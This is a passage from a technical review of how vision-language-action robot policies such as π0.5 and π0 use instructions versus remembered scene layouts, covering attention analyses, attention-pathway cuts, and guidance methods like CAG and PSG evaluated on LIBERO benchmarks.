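| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

These numbers look like a scene shortcut. But the crossed test gave a different result for π0.5, with only 36 of 200 first gripper closures at the scene's original target. The two teams used different requests and scoring rules, and perhaps different checkpoints, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

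In a second test, Jiang and colleagues corrupted the instruction and measured success on the original task. They either replaced object names with random nouns or replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, built from templates that can produce requests such as "Please inspect the rusty volcano carefully". Each cell gives success with the original instruction, random nouns and a random sentence, in that order.

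| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% / 96.6% / 64.9% | 98.0% / 81.5% / 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% / 94.4% / 52.8% | 97.5% / 75.2% / 4.0% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% / 92.6% / 87.0% | 97.0% / 49.0% / 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% / 83.4% / 49.2% | 97.2% / 61.4% / 12.0% |

Random sentences lowered success everywhere, so the text affects all four policies. The mild effect of random nouns is harder to interpret because the procedure misses some object names in LIBERO instructions. It finds them by matching against a list of 45 words that doesn't include "soup", "milk", "ketchup" or "stove". In an instruction to put the milk in the basket, it would therefore replace only "basket". By my count of the published list, five of the ten Object targets would keep their full names.

 

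Applying each model's own output layer to its intermediate activations showed how far the planned movement shifted at each stage when the instruction changed. Random sentences generally shifted it most, the name of another visible object less, and the name of an absent object least. This confirms that the text affects the computation, but the measure is distance from the original plan in any direction, so a large shift doesn't show that the plan turned towards the requested object.

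Jiang and colleagues estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action by adding up the vectors that the action tokens receive from each input through attention and comparing their lengths. The instruction's share for π0.5 was between 25.6% and 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. These shares don't measure influence on behaviour, because a long vector may change nothing and a short one can determine which way the arm goes if later layers are sensitive to it.

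Fine-tuning also reorganised the activations at the instruction tokens. Jiang and colleagues broke them into 12 components and asked how much of each component's variance the scene explains once the target is known:

U(scene) = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

R² is the share of variance that the listed factors explain, and U(target) is defined the same way with the roles swapped. From the second layer onwards, fine-tuning raised U(scene) and lowered U(target) for all 12 components. A probe could still recover the name, but the scene now accounted for more of the variation. Jiang and colleagues say that none of these analyses establishes why the policies fail.

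### A small internal change with a large effect

The patching study *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compares the effect of a changed instruction with the amount of internal change it causes. For the second quantity it uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations for the same inputs under the original and the changed instructions, with one row per input and the average row subtracted. Then

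CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the inputs keep the same pattern of similarities to one another, and it falls as that pattern changes.

For most corruptions of GR00T N1.7's instructions, the two measures roughly agreed. Synonyms changed the activations little, and an empty instruction changed them most. The exception was the reversed directions described earlier, which had large estimated effects but changed CKA little. The paper suggests that direction words have very similar internal representations because they occur in similar contexts.

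The mismatch may also come from how CKA is defined. CKA subtracts the average activation before making a comparison, so if a changed word adds the same vector to every activation, CKA stays at exactly 1, however strongly later layers respond to that vector. An evaluator who used CKA to screen for important words could therefore miss the ones that determine whether the policy chooses left or right. The mismatch wasn't clear in π0.5, whose activations kept much the same structure under most corruptions.

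### Where the object's name attends

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether π0.5 fails to locate a moved object or locates it but goes elsewhere. They first measured the attention from the tokens of an object's name to the patches that show the object in the main camera's image. They divided this by the average for a patch in that image and called the result name attention. Because a conspicuous object might attract attention whatever the request, they also measured attention to the same patches from the name of another object in the scene, as a control. The table gives averages over nine moved objects.

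| Policy | Attention from the object's own name | Attention from another object's name |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

In π0.5, name attention follows the object. Moving a wine bottle raised the share of name attention on its new position from 0% to 30%. PaliGemma, the starting point for all three π models, showed the same shift without robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST did not.

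The difference was already present before LIBERO fine-tuning. For all nine objects, the π0.5 base model had higher name attention on the moved object than the π0 and π0-FAST base models. The difference therefore probably arose during pretraining on robot data, although these comparisons don't show which part of that training mattered.

π0.5 nevertheless returned to the object's training place in most rollouts. The location might have no influence on the action, or it might have some influence that something else outweighs. Attention maps can't distinguish between these, so Zhang and colleagues blocked the routes by which the instruction reaches the action.

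### Two routes from instruction to action

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement by two routes. The action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or they can attend to image tokens that have already taken information from it through their own attention. Zhang and colleagues call these the direct pathway and the grounding pathway. "Image route" is a more neutral name for the grounding pathway, because the information it carries differs between models.

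To cut a route, they change the attention weights from token i to token j:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √d + m(i, j) )

q and k are the query and key vectors, and d is their dimension. The mask m is 0 for a permitted link and −∞ for a blocked one, so a blocked link has a weight of exactly zero.

| Attention link | Image-route cut | Direct cut |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens to instruction | Blocked | Open |
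| Action tokens to instruction | Open | Blocked |
| Action tokens to images | Open | Open |
| Instruction tokens to images | Open | Open |

Each cut applies in every layer, attention head and flow-matching step, since one open layer could let the information through. The image-route cut covers both cameras. In π0, the direct cut must also stop the robot-state token from attending to the instruction, or that token could pass the information to the action tokens.

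Instruction tokens can take information from the images under either cut (last row of the table), so the direct route might carry a location found in the current image as well as a remembered one. In the apple and banana patching experiments, later text tokens contained target locations. We therefore can't tell from the links alone which kind of information a route carries.

### Checking the cuts

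A mistake in the masking code could leave a link open or close one too many. Zhang and colleagues used four checks that catch such mistakes:

1. Run the modified code with no links blocked. The planned movement must match the released policy's exactly.
2. Apply the image-route cut and reorder the words of the instruction. The image tokens' keys and values must stay the same in every layer.
3. Apply the direct cut and overwrite the instruction's keys and values with other numbers. The planned movement must stay the same.
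4. Repeat the second and third checks without the cuts. This time the quantities must change, or the checks could not have detected a leak.

Both cuts passed in all 250 rollouts of each condition. One trace of the instruction remains, because the position numbers of the action tokens depend on its length. A one-token difference in length changed π0.5's planned motion by a median of 0.007 in normalised units, and always by less than a tenth of the plan's largest value.

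### What the cuts did to π0.5 and π0

Zhang and colleagues ran both models on the five object swaps from the crossed test. The table gives the number of first closes at each place in 200 rollouts. The first column uses the strict count, which can credit only three of the five tasks, so its maximum is 120.

| Model | Cut | Moved object | Its training place | Other training place | Elsewhere | Task successes |
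|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| π0.5 | Image route | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| π0.5 | Direct route | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| π0.5 | Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |
| π0 | None | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| π0 | Image route | 0 | 126 | 72 | 2 | 22 |
| π0 | Direct route | 0 | 198 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| π0 | Both | 2 | 128 | 69 | 1 | 19 |

Cutting the image route reduced the 29 reaches to zero, though it should have had no effect on them if π0.5 made no use of the object's current location. Cutting the direct route more than doubled the reaches and raised task successes from 15 to 81. General damage from the masks could explain the fall in reaches but hardly the rise. In a repeat with 250 rollouts per condition, cutting the image route reduced the strict count from 35 to 0, and cutting the direct route raised it to 71. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current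 location already guides π0.5 but that a remembered place, carried by the direct route, often overrides it. They later base a guidance method on the two cuts.

In the row with both cuts, nothing about the instruction except its length could affect the movement, but the gripper still closed at the object's training place in 86 rollouts and at the other training place in 74. The arm evidently goes to one of the two training places based on the scene alone, so some of the uncut policy's 119 returns may not have needed the instruction.

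Narrower cuts help locate the information. Blocking image tokens from attending to only the requested object's name reduced the reaches to zero, while blocking action tokens from attending to only that name left them at 30. The action tokens could presumably still get the same information from other tokens in the instruction, which can attend to the name.

Another experiment tested whether the direct route can send the arm to a remembered place. In the orange juice task, Zhang and colleagues let the image tokens attend to the normal instruction but gave the action tokens the instruction for a second object. The gripper first closed at the second object's training place in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with none when the action tokens received the normal instruction or no instruction. When the researchers also cut the image route, the gripper went there in all 50 rollouts, compared with 30 when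 the action tokens received no instruction. In the alphabet soup task, however, the second instruction only freed the arm from the soup's training place, as the direct cut did. Instructions seem to differ in how strongly they direct the arm to a remembered place.

### Why familiar scenes hide the conflict

With every object in its original position, π0.5 reached the target in all 200 rollouts before the direct cut and in 199 after it. It completed the task in 196 rollouts both times. The current location V(S) and the remembered location M(S) are the same in these scenes, so removing the remembered one has almost no effect. In the repeat with 250 rollouts, the policy reached the target 249 times with the direct cut and 213 times with the image-route cut. Either route is usually sufficient alone, and training on such scenes does little to favor one over the other.

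*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) masked similar links on the original LIBERO tasks, with 200 rollouts per suite. Its results for π0.5 show how the direct route can look unimportant.

| Blocked links in π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Action tokens to instruction | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 86.0% |
| Action tokens to all text, including start and newline tokens | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
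| Images and text to each other | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Images and text to each other, and action tokens to all text | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |

The second row is the closest match to the direct cut, and it agrees with the result from Zhang and colleagues. The Goal result is especially useful because that suite requires the instruction. With the direct route closed, π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of Goal rollouts, so the image tokens must have carried enough of the instruction to identify the task.

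Blocking attention between images and text reduced success on Goal to about the level of guessing. This intervention is broader than the image-route cut because it also stops the instruction tokens from attending to the images, so it can't show which direction of attention the policy needed.

A collapse in success doesn't necessarily mean that a policy lacked the information it needed. On Long, success was zero when images and text couldn't attend to each other, but 71.5% when the action tokens also couldn't attend to the text, so the images evidently contained enough information to complete most of these tasks. A plausible explanation for the collapse is that text tokens processed without any image were so unlike those in training that they disrupted the action expert. Even blocking only the start and newline tokens, which have no meaning for the task, lowered success on Long from 93.5%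 to 57.5%. Shi and colleagues therefore treat their cuts as tests of what a policy needs under one particular intervention.

### How attention maps would have misled an evaluator

π0.5's name attention followed the moved object, but the arm usually didn't go there, so this attention was a poor guide to the arm's movement. The action tokens' attention was no better a guide to the effect of the direct cut. The cut more than doubled the number of reaches, but in the median rollout it barely changed these tokens' attention to the moved object, which was 1.04 times its previous level.

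After the image-route cut, the name tokens could still attend to the moved object, and the action tokens could still attend to the name tokens, but the policy never reached the object under the strict count. Any location information the name tokens held wasn't enough to direct the arm by that route.

Attention maps can also make a policy look less capable than it is. When Jiang and colleagues changed π0.5's request from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm picked up the tomato sauce. Generalizing from this example would understate π0.5's ability to locate named objects, because barbecue sauce is an exception in tests by Zhang and colleagues. In all ten images they checked, its patches received less attention from its own name than from some other object's name. For alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice,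 the object's own name always produced the most attention.

### Why other models need their own tests

With only the image route open, π0 moved the gripper to the requested object's training place in 198 of 200 rollouts. With only the direct route open, the pattern was almost the same as with both routes closed. The instruction therefore seems to influence π0 mainly through its image tokens, but these supply the object's remembered place from training. This doesn't fit the description of the image route as a grounding pathway.

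Differences between the image tokens of π0.5 and π0 support this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the requested object's name with that of another visible object and measured how much each image token's keys changed. In π0.5, the keys changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much in patches showing the two named objects as in patches showing neither. In π0, they changed only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much, so the name mostly affected other parts of the image.

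In OpenVLA, the instruction can't reach the actions through the image tokens, because those tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it. When Shi and colleagues blocked OpenVLA's action tokens from attending to the text, success fell to zero on all four suites. The image tokens in MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 can't attend to the instruction either. In such models, blocking attention from the actions to the text would remove the whole request, including any location the text tokens had taken from the images. Blocking attention from the text to the images would be more informative, because the action expert would still receive the object's name but would have to locate the object in the images.

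## Repairing the suspected cause and testing again

A repair can also test a diagnosis. Suppose a policy misses a moved object because it associates the instruction with the object's position in training. Weakening that association should then make the gripper go to the object, strengthening it should make the gripper go back to the training position, and an equally large change elsewhere in the policy should have neither effect. A repair that raises the score without passing these checks may still be useful, but it's weak evidence about the cause.

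Developers can change the training data, the training procedure, or the way the finished policy generates movements. The last option gives the cleanest test because it leaves the weights unchanged, whereas two separately trained policies can differ in many ways.

### Adding counterfactual labels

The bridging object in the two-camera experiment weakened the link between view and task, but it required new recordings. *CAST* (2025) describes a way to reuse existing ones. A vision-language model suggests other instructions the robot could have received at the same moment, along with the actions that would carry them out. The same image then appears with several instructions and correct actions, so the image alone no longer determines the action.

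The experiment compared a policy trained with these counterfactual labels to an otherwise identical standard policy trained only on descriptions of what the robot had done. In navigation, the standard policy mostly ignored the instruction but still did well on requests such as moving between rows of chairs, where avoiding collisions is nearly enough to succeed. In manipulation scenes with distractors, it often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth. The policy with counterfactual labels succeeded twice as often.

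The wavering suggests that the standard policy had trouble choosing between actions, not performing them. But the extra labels also gave the other policy more training examples. A good control would add the same number of labels that only reword the original instruction.

### Protecting the backbone from the action expert

In π0, the action expert starts training with random weights, and its errors also change the weights of the pretrained backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests the idea that this damages the backbone's grasp of language. Let h be the backbone's output and θ its weights. The expert receives sg(h), where sg is a stop-gradient: it passes the values forward but blocks the training signal on the way back, so that

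∂L(action) / ∂θ = 0

The backbone learns about the robot separately by predicting actions as discrete tokens, and it can continue training on ordinary image and text data. In a table-clearing task, the insulated model followed instructions better than both π0 and a model trained with neither the stop-gradient nor the extra image and text data.

According to *APT*, π0.5 uses this technique. Insulation may help explain why π0.5 can still locate moved objects by name when π0 can't, though nobody has isolated it as the cause. It isn't a complete repair, since π0.5 still usually goes to the training location.

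*APT* also tests the stop-gradient separately from pretraining the action expert. In the first stage, the expert learns to predict movements from images alone while the backbone stays frozen. In the second, the policy also receives instructions. The table shows success rates on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark with randomised layouts.

| Training | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
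|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone and expert together | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Stop-gradient | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Stop-gradient, pretrained expert | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Pretrained expert, then both together | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

The stop-gradient alone made little difference except with unseen containers, where it reduced performance. With a pretrained expert, the policy did well whether or not gradients from the expert reached the backbone. This suggests that those gradients don't always damage instruction following. It doesn't show that pretraining removed a shortcut, because an expert with more training may simply control the robot better.

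### Separating the scene from the instruction during training

LangForce, which Lian and colleagues introduced in January 2026, starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The vision-only prior p(a | v) describes which actions are likely in this scene whatever the request. The remaining factor measures how much more likely the instruction becomes once the action is known. Its logarithm is

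log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

and LangForce rewards the policy for making this large.

For example, suppose a scene allows two equally common tasks, putting a bowl on the stove or in a drawer. Without seeing the action, the chance of the stove instruction is 1/2. A movement that only makes sense for the stove raises that chance to 1, which scores log 2. Reaching for the bowl fits both tasks, so it scores 0. If the scene allows only one task, the instruction is certain from the start and every demonstrated action scores 0. So the ideal version of this objective gives no reward in exactly those datasets where a policy doesn't need the instruction.

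The model has 64 extra tokens, called action queries, which pass information from the backbone to the action expert. Each token can attend only to earlier ones. In one branch, the queries come after both image and instruction. In the other, they come between the two, so they have access only to the image. The total loss is

L = (1 − λ) L(with instruction) + λ L(vision only) − βR

where the first two terms are errors in predicting the movement, R is an estimate of the log ratio, λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Only the first branch runs on the robot.

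The estimate R is less direct than the formula. It compares how well the model predicts the instruction with and without the queries from the vision-only branch. Those queries contain only information from the image, so in principle they can't add anything about the instruction that the image doesn't provide. Training on R may still shape the network usefully, but R doesn't measure how much the chosen action depends on the instruction.

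On SimplerEnv, the average success rate was 55.2% for the baseline, 57.5% with the queries alone and 66.5% with the full method. In a real-robot test, four vegetables shared a scene, so the policy needed the name to choose between them. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71.

LangForce does worse than π0.5 when objects move. Under LIBERO-PRO's position changes, *APT* reports success rates of 11% on Spatial, 10% on Object and 4% on Goal for LangForce, compared with 20%, 17% and 38% for π0.5. The paper suggests that tying actions closely to language suppressed the visual cues needed to adapt to a new layout. An instruction shortcut would also lower success when objects move, since a policy can depend heavily on the word "butter" and still use it to recall where the butter was in training.

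*APT* also reports a large advantage for LangForce when the instruction changes, with 48%, 10% and 11% on the three suites against 1%, 1% and 0% for π0.5. The low π0.5 figures may result from the fault in LIBERO-PRO's released code that gives the policy the original instruction instead of the changed one. Zhang and colleagues measured 54.8%, 10.6% and 23.4% for π0.5 on the same kind of test, which would leave LangForce with no advantage.

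### Strengthening the whole instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), from Fang and colleagues, needs no retraining in its simplest form. At each decision, the policy plans one movement with the instruction, a(ℓ), and one without it, a(∅). The robot then carries out

a = a(∅) + ω( a(ℓ) − a(∅) )

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. A larger ω amplifies the difference the instruction makes. If the plan ends 10 centimetres further right with the instruction than without it, ω = 1.5 increases that difference to 15 centimetres. In a second version, a separate model trained without language supplies a(∅).

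The table shows average success on LIBERO-CF, where the robot is instructed to do a new task in a familiar scene. Each cell gives the result without guidance, with the simple version of guidance, and with the separately trained model.

| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the scene's original task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% / 0.9% / 2.1% | 78.6% / 76.3% / 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6% / 9.6% / 10.4% | 45.0% / 27.6% / 25.8% |
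| π0.5 | 13.2% / 16.8% / 21.7% | 60.9% / 43.5% / 36.2% |

CAG stopped the robot from doing the wrong task in many trials, but the robot did the requested task in only a few of them. For π0, the simple version of CAG lowered completions of the original task by 17 points but didn't raise completions of the requested task. A drop in the wrong behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a repair worked.

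CAG has a more basic problem when an object has been moved, because it multiplies both of the instruction's effects. In the pathway-cut experiments on π0.5, the instruction steered the arm towards the object's new position through one pathway (the grounding effect) and towards its position in training through the other (the direct effect).

Suppose the butter has moved to the right. The grounding effect pushes the arm right by 1 unit, the direct effect (the shortcut) pushes it left by 3, and the scene alone pushes it neither way. If the effects add, the arm moves left by 2. With ω = 1.5, it moves left by 3, because the shortcut is the larger of the two effects.

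Zhang and colleagues observed this with the alphabet soup. With CAG, π0.5 reached the moved can in 5 of 50 rollouts, down from 21, and most of the gripper's other first closes were on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. With the orange juice, CAG raised the number from 14 to 47. This difference is consistent with their tests of the direct route, in which the instruction for the soup drew the arm to the soup's training position, but the instruction for the orange juice didn't noticeably draw it to the juice's.

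### Adjusting the two effects separately

Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) uses the pathway cuts to estimate each effect. At every flow-matching step, Zhang and colleagues compute the predicted velocity v of the action chunk three times from the same noisy chunk: once normally, once with the main camera's image tokens unable to attend to object names, and once with the action tokens unable to attend to the instruction. The differences are

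grounding effect = v − v(images cannot attend to names)

direct effect = v − v(actions cannot attend to the instruction)

and the policy then uses

v′ = v + a(grounding effect) − b(direct effect)

with a = 5 and b = 1. In the butter example, this gives −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, so the arm goes right. The gripper's opening and closing stay under the control of the original velocity. A decision takes about 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary policy.

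The comparison below uses LIBERO-PRO's Position test. The averages cover the Object, Goal and Spatial suites, with 500 rollouts each. RSS, from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, combines further training on reworded instructions with guidance that has the same form as CAG. The last column gives success on unaltered LIBERO, where the figures for RSS and APT come from their developers.

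| Policy | Average Reach | Average success | Reach on Object | Standard LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.6% | 31.7% | 22.0% | 96.7% |
| π0.5 with CAG | 61.1% | 29.6% | 26.6% | 87.7% |
| π0.5 with PSG | 76.5% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 95.2% |
| RSS | 78.7% | 46.1% | 78.8% | 96.6% |
| APT | 54.9% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 96.1% |

Only the first three rows share the same weights. RSS is a separately fine-tuned π0.5. APT has a different backbone and its own action expert, so its low score isn't a before-and-after comparison of the same model.

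RSS strengthens the whole instruction and scores highest, which is hard to reconcile with the argument against doing so. Its additional training may have changed what the instruction's two routes carry. Zhang and colleagues tested only the complete method, so their results don't separate the effect of the training from that of the guidance.

PSG has better evidence that its gain comes from the suspected cause. In a separate set of 200 Object rollouts, the ordinary policy reached 42 moved objects. Strengthening only the grounding effect raised this to 89, removing only the direct effect raised it to 75, and doing both raised it to 105. On three of the tasks, subtracting the grounding effect lowered the count from 18 out of 60 to 2.

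As expected, the method also failed when attention from an object's name doesn't follow the object. This is the case in π0, where the same guidance produced 6 reaches and no successes in 500 rollouts. It is also the case for the barbecue sauce in π0.5, and PSG added no reaches for it in the Position test. A push of equal size in an unrelated direction would be a useful further control.

The scores in the table come from a single noise seed. The team also chose a and b on 11 tasks, using ten of the 50 evaluation start states. On the 280 Object rollouts that share neither a task nor a start state with that selection, PSG still raised Reach from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%. With a second noise seed, Reach rose from 22.6% to 51.4% on the full Object suite. Neither check covers Goal or Spatial, so the size of the gain is less certain there.

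PSG is also less effective when the target has moved far. For targets in the Goal scenes that had moved more than 30 centimetres, it raised Reach from 24% to 50%. Replacing the grounding effect with a push towards the object's true position raised Reach to 81%, so about three-fifths of the remaining misses happened because the policy's own signal was too weak or pointed the wrong way.

### Better targets or better motor skill

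A repaired policy may score higher because it grasps and carries objects better, even though the shortcut is still in place. This is a serious objection to judging any repair by success alone, particularly when the repair involves more training. Measuring the reach rate addresses part of the objection, and measuring the success rate among rollouts with a reach addresses more of it.

On the Object suite, the ordinary π0.5 completed the task in 83 of the 110 rollouts in which it reached the object. With PSG, it did so in 204 of 263. The success rate after a reach rose only slightly, from 75% to 78%. At the old rate, 263 reaches would have led to about 198 successes, so roughly 115 of the 121 additional successes came from choosing the right target more often.

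In the Spatial suite, by contrast, the whole gain came after the gripper first closed. Both versions reached the bowl in 450 of 500 rollouts, and successes among those rose from 226 to 262. Many of these tests move the plate instead of the bowl, so the policy may have become better at finding the plate, or it may have carried the bowl more reliably. Recording where the gripper opens would show which.

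A repair that worked can also look like a failure if it is judged only by task success. With PSG, π0.5 reached the moved orange juice in all 50 rollouts, up from 14, but completed the task in only 7, up from 3.

Retrained policies need additional controls because extra training can improve performance overall. One control is a second policy that gets the same amount of extra training without the change meant to remove the shortcut. Another is to give the policy the correct target location before and after the repair, as in the tests with moved objects. If the repair removed a scene shortcut, the policy should also complete the original task less often when given a wrong instruction.

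Some robustness scores rise when a policy uses a shortcut. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* averages success over nine versions of the instruction, one of which is blank. Adding the guidance component raised π0.5's success with a blank instruction from 50.1% to 70.5%. With no instruction, the guidance formula has no difference to strengthen, so this gain presumably comes from a change in training. The 70.5% success rate is very close to the 71.4% average of the model that Lian and colleagues trained with all instructions hidden, so recognising the task from the scene could explain all of it. Doing so may be a sensible fallback for a robot that receives no instruction, but success with a blank instruction isn't evidence that the robot follows the instructions it does receive.

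### Planning in the open

Developers can also build a system so that the choice of target is explicit from the start. A general-purpose model selects the object and the next step, and a separate controller carries out that step. An evaluator can then read the chosen target from a log instead of inferring it from the gripper's path.

*Do Agentic Policies Need to Look at Every Step?* (Liu, Chen and Zheng, 2026) tests such a system with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a simulated arm. Software uses depth cameras to estimate the positions of each object's faces, edges and centre, and marks each position as observed, inferred from the object's known shape, or unavailable. The model refers to parts by name, such as the top face of the blue block, and the software fills in the current coordinates. After an object moves, the system must measure its position again instead of reusing the old one. In the earlier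 notation, this builds G = V(S) into the program, which has no stored place M(S) to use instead.

The comparison system used the same model, cameras and motor skills but worked directly from images. Each task had 50 layouts, with 200 seconds per attempt. The system with explicit geometry moved a tower in 42 layouts, and the image-based system did so in 15. For a bridge with a tower on top, the counts were 28 and 12. Both systems put a ring on a peg almost every time.

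In another test, the model wrote a control program and revised it three times, and the program then ran without the model. On 100 new layouts, programs with access to the explicit geometry stacked three cubes in an average of 81.4% of attempts, versus 70.8% for programs that had to process the images themselves. Since both kinds of program used the same motor skills, much of the benefit probably came from more accurate positions. The experiments didn't include a VLA or test for recall.

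*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the model finer control. The model picks small named steps, such as moving in one direction or closing the gripper, and a fixed program converts each step into a short, bounded motion. The model also keeps a list of subtasks and checks the images to see whether each one is complete.

An explicit plan shows which object the model selected and, if it includes coordinates, the location the system assigned to that object. It doesn't guarantee that the robot's movement depends on the plan. In most of its failed arithmetic trials, ReasoningVLA wrote the correct answer and then picked up a different block. When one model writes both the plan and the commands, an evaluator can test whether the commands depend on the plan by changing the object's name in the plan and checking whether the commands change too. A fixed controller that accepts only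 the planned coordinates removes most of this doubt, but a VLA used as the controller could introduce its own shortcuts.

A robot may also fail to carry out a correct plan. In *LIBERO-Agent*, Diao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured planning and execution separately for seven general-purpose models. The models chose which camera images and sensor readings to inspect and issued short sequences of hand movements, with no ready-made grasping skill. The table shows ten tasks that are hard to interpret but need only simple movements. A model gets credit for a task only if it is right in all three attempts.

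| Model | Identified the target | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90% | 0% |

The weaker models usually identify the right object but can't handle it, whereas OpenVLA-OFT skillfully performed the wrong task on LIBERO-CF. On harder short tasks, such as opening a microwave or inserting a tube, GPT-6 Astra completed two of five and the others completed none.

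Some of these failures came from missing information about where things were. GPT-6 Astra completed 50% of the ten short tasks without depth images and camera calibration, and 70% with them. On the hardest long tasks, its failures more often came from one step disturbing another than from a single bad movement. In one case, it put an object in the way of a later step.

In the main test, the models received no demonstrations, so they couldn't fall back on a place learned from LIBERO demonstrations. Diao and colleagues then gave three of the models a video of a successful attempt at each long task, with or without the recorded actions from another episode. GPT-6 Astra completed 36.0% of the stages with no demonstration, 66.2% with the video alone, and 58.0% with the video and the recorded actions. The team suspects that the recorded actions encouraged movements that didn't fit the current episode.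 But Claude Opus 5 did better with the recorded actions than without them, and ten tasks are too few to settle the matter. Moving the objects after the model has received the recorded actions would show whether it adapts the demonstrated movement or repeats it.
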